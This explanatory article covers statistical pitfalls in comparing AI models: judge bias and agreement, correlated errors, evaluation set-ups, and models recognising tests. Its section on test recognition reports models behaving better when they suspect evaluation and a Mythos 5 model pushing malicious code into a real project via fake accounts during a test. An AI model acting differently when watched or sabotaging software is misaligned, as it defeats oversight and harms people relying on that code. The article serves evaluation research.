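The team can check whether the differences are real by collecting new answers, which requires no assumption about the shape of the curve. The search used 100,000 answers, but 100 new answers from each model to each of the 20 best prompts would add only 4,000. If the models are identical, the average gap in the new answers will be close to zero. The team must exclude the original answers from this calculation because chance differences in them helped determine which prompts were selected.

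New answers to the chosen prompts show only whether the models differ on those prompts. A broader claim, such as "A flatters users who mention their job", needs to be tested on prompts that weren't used to come up with it. Kempf and colleagues measured accuracy on new prompts. They also report how often a judge model accepts a proposed difference on the data used to generate it, but they treat this only as a test of consistency.

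### Judges with their own habits

New answers do not correct a biased judge, which would probably make the same mistakes on them. A first check is whether several judges agree, but raw agreement can mislead, because two judges who pass nearly everything will agree nearly always. Cohen's kappa, which Sadeghi and Becker used to compare models' failures, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

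Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two judges.

Zhang and colleagues used three judge models to check answers against OpenAI's specification. The judges had a Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of 0.42. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5%, 72.4% and 76.8% of 5,000 answers, or about 72% on average. The judges flagged 48.1%, 35.5% and 36.5% of the answers, or 40% on average. Two judges flagging at random at that rate would agree on 52% of answers (0.4² + 0.6²), so kappa is (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.42.

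At this level of agreement, the rule for combining the judges' verdicts can change the result a lot. When Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as flagged if any one judge objected, rather than requiring a majority to object, the share of highly divisive requests on which all five OpenAI models were flagged rose from 9.7% to 49.4%.

Which judge was stricter varied from answer to answer. A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 passed the answer because it contained no false statements, while Claude 4 Sonnet flagged the omissions. On a question about how banks assess loans, Claude 4 Sonnet passed the answer, while o3 flagged the lack of a disclaimer about financial advice. A team that relies on a single judge could therefore find that one model breaks the rules more often than another, and get the opposite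 result with a different judge.

All three judges were among the twelve models in the study, and o3 judged some of its own answers. Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 each wrote about a third of the requests, and Claude 4 Opus also wrote the scoring guide. Zhang and colleagues note that the three writers favoured different styles and topics. Safety measures blocked many attempts to write high-risk requests, so dangerous biology and chemistry are underrepresented. Any of this could make one developer's models look unusual. Splitting the results by writer would be a simple check, because a real difference between two models should appear on all three writers' requests.

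### Judges that favour similar models

There is good evidence that judges overrate models that resemble them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They used the most accurate model from each developer as a judge and marked another model's answer as correct whenever it matched the judge's. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer, and underrated more accurate ones.

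In an invented example, two models each answer 70% of questions correctly. On 5% of all questions, the model is right but the judge is wrong and marks the answer down. On another 15%, both are wrong, and the judge accepts the model's answer if it matches its own. The model from another family matches the judge on 60% of these, so it gains 9 points and scores 70 − 5 + 9 = 74%. The model from the judge's own family matches on 90%, so it gains 13.5 points and scores 78.5%. The test then shows a gap of 4.5 points between two equally accurate models.

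Choosing a judge from a third family does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine judges marked free-text answers by 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, which had an answer key, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

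Goel and colleagues found that judges also gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, regardless of who developed them. Accuracy explains part of this, since good models resemble good judges. But after they controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. They could not make a model less similar to the judge without also changing its abilities, so the result does not prove that similarity causes the higher scores.

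Both studies concern right and wrong answers, where the bias is easy to measure. Flattery and caution have no answer key, so a team needs people to label a sample of each model's answers. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating every combination of judge and model separately. Some differences can be checked without a judge. For example, Kempf and colleagues searched the text of the answers and confirmed that the share containing equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1% between two versions of a Gemini model.

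### The set-up around the model

People who compare two models are also comparing the instructions, settings and software around each one. One example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles without stated rules or goals. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026, but Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, points out that it did so only in a special set-up. In the standard set-up it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize's figures as quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that month. The same model's scores therefore differed by about 30 points, which would normally look like a large difference in ability if the scores came from two models.

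ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about an earlier model, explains how the two set-ups differ. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted one preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's score by set-up and by reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

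| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More effort added 24 points in the standard set-up and almost nothing in the adapted one, where there was hardly any room to improve. A team therefore cannot measure the effect of one setting and subtract it from results under other settings.

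The set-up can even reverse the ranking of two developers' models. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official set-up, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. The official software discarded the OpenAI model's reasoning after every action. When OpenAI switched on two settings of its own service, which kept the reasoning and summarised old material, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose to 38.3%.

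François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, replied that general-purpose settings available to all customers are acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that using different settings for different developers can make a comparison unequal. Identical settings can also make it unequal if one model depends on a feature that the shared software lacks. Comparisons under identical settings and under each developer's recommended settings measure different things, and a difference that appears in both is more likely to come from the models themselves.

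Randomness settings can exaggerate a small difference. Temperature controls how often a model departs from its most probable next token, and at zero it always picks that token. Suppose the choice between refusing and answering depends on the first token, and at a temperature of 1 model A refuses 55% of the time and model B 45%. At zero, A always refuses and B never does, so the gap grows from 10 points to 100.

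Hidden instructions and filters also affect the answers. A chat app may tell a model to be brief or cautious, while the same model gets no such instruction when reached through the developer's programming interface. Filters can block an answer before the user sees it, as probably happened with Claude 4 Opus's answers about biology in Zhang and colleagues' study.

Model updates can also have undocumented effects. Kempf and colleagues tested two Gemini versions, "gemini-2.5-flash-lite" and a preview dated September 2025, that differed in ways Google had not documented. A team that recorded only the product name, not these identifiers, could have mistaken a change between versions for a difference between developers. Recording the full identifier and running all the models over the same days reduces this risk. If a service might change without notice, the team can repeat some prompts at the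 end and compare the new answers with the original ones.

### Models that recognise the test

If two models recognise tests at different rates, a test can show a difference that does not exist in ordinary use. Suppose two models each take a forbidden shortcut in 20% of ordinary tasks and never do so when they recognise a test. Model A recognises 90% of tests and model B 40%. A takes the shortcut in 0.1 × 20% = 2% of tests and B in 0.6 × 20% = 12%, so B looks six times worse. The same process can hide a real difference if the worse model is better at recognising tests.

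In 96% of runs in a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The figure does not show how often the model concluded that it was being evaluated, or how much its behaviour changed.

Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about work at the safety organisation Apollo Research, reports experiments in which removing a model's awareness of being tested led to more covert harmful behaviour, and adding it led to less. Researchers comparing two models could raise or lower this awareness in both and check whether the difference in their behaviour changes.

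How often a model mentions being tested is a poor measure of how often it recognises a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. Yet Opus 4.6 said it thought it was being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Counting mentions would make the newer model seem much less aware of tests. Discarding the answers that mention a test would also leave in most of the answers where the model recognised one.

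Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project during an AISI test, and later Claude models behaved better when researchers recreated the situation. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagreed in October 2026 about whether improved training or the newer models' awareness of being evaluated explained the improvement. The dispute is hard to resolve because either explanation would predict better scores in the test, although only improved training would predict better behaviour elsewhere.

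A model that recognises a test may look worse as a result. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. Such reasoning might lead a model to attack more in tests than in ordinary use. But Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

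More realistic tests should narrow the gap between testing and use. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes scenarios that Anthropic builds from real internal transcripts and realistic infrastructure. Anthropic also accepts that it measures test recognition imperfectly and that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

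### Why five models are not five witnesses

If a prompt has one effect on Qwen and another on five other models, that doesn't by itself show that Qwen is unusual, because the five may agree due to something they share. DeepSeek's distilled versions of Llama and Qwen, for example, learned from the same samples. If both respond to a prompt in the same way, those samples may be the cause. The result would then be evidence about one set of training data, not about two families.

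Such links are not always public. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Across all pairs of the 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models agreed more when they shared a developer or an architecture, but more accurate models also agreed more, even when they shared neither. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, though, so even two strangers would agree more often than random choice predicts.

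Goel and colleagues measured similarity with a metric that accounts for each model's accuracy and the probability it gives to every option. Among 130 models, the better ones made more similar mistakes, even when only models from different developers were compared. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

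Later work translates this overlap into a number of independent votes. If k models have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.391, so the effective number was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the questions, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, however, and Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings.

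The problem also affects newer and more accurate models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. The three judges were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

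Treating such votes as independent makes a comparison look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues had ten smaller judges vote on sets of 100 pairs of responses, giving 1,000 votes per set. In one category of questions, the difference was significant in 79% of the sets when the test counted every vote separately, but in only 52% when it counted each pair once. The responses in each pair did differ in quality, so the first test was right about the winner, but it would overstate the certainty just as much if the two systems were equally good.

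*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1 and is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who knew nothing and always answered close to 50% would have errors with a correlation near 1, so these correlations alone do not show that the models learned the same mistakes.

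The number of developers is therefore a poor guide to how many independent results a team has. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, errors were about as correlated among leading models from different developers (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between leading models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07. Testing models that vary in ability as well as developer may thus provide more independent evidence. But these correlations are for mistakes in judging answers, and they may be higher or lower for flattery or refusals. A team can estimate them from its own results by checking how often the models depart from their usual behaviour on the same prompts.
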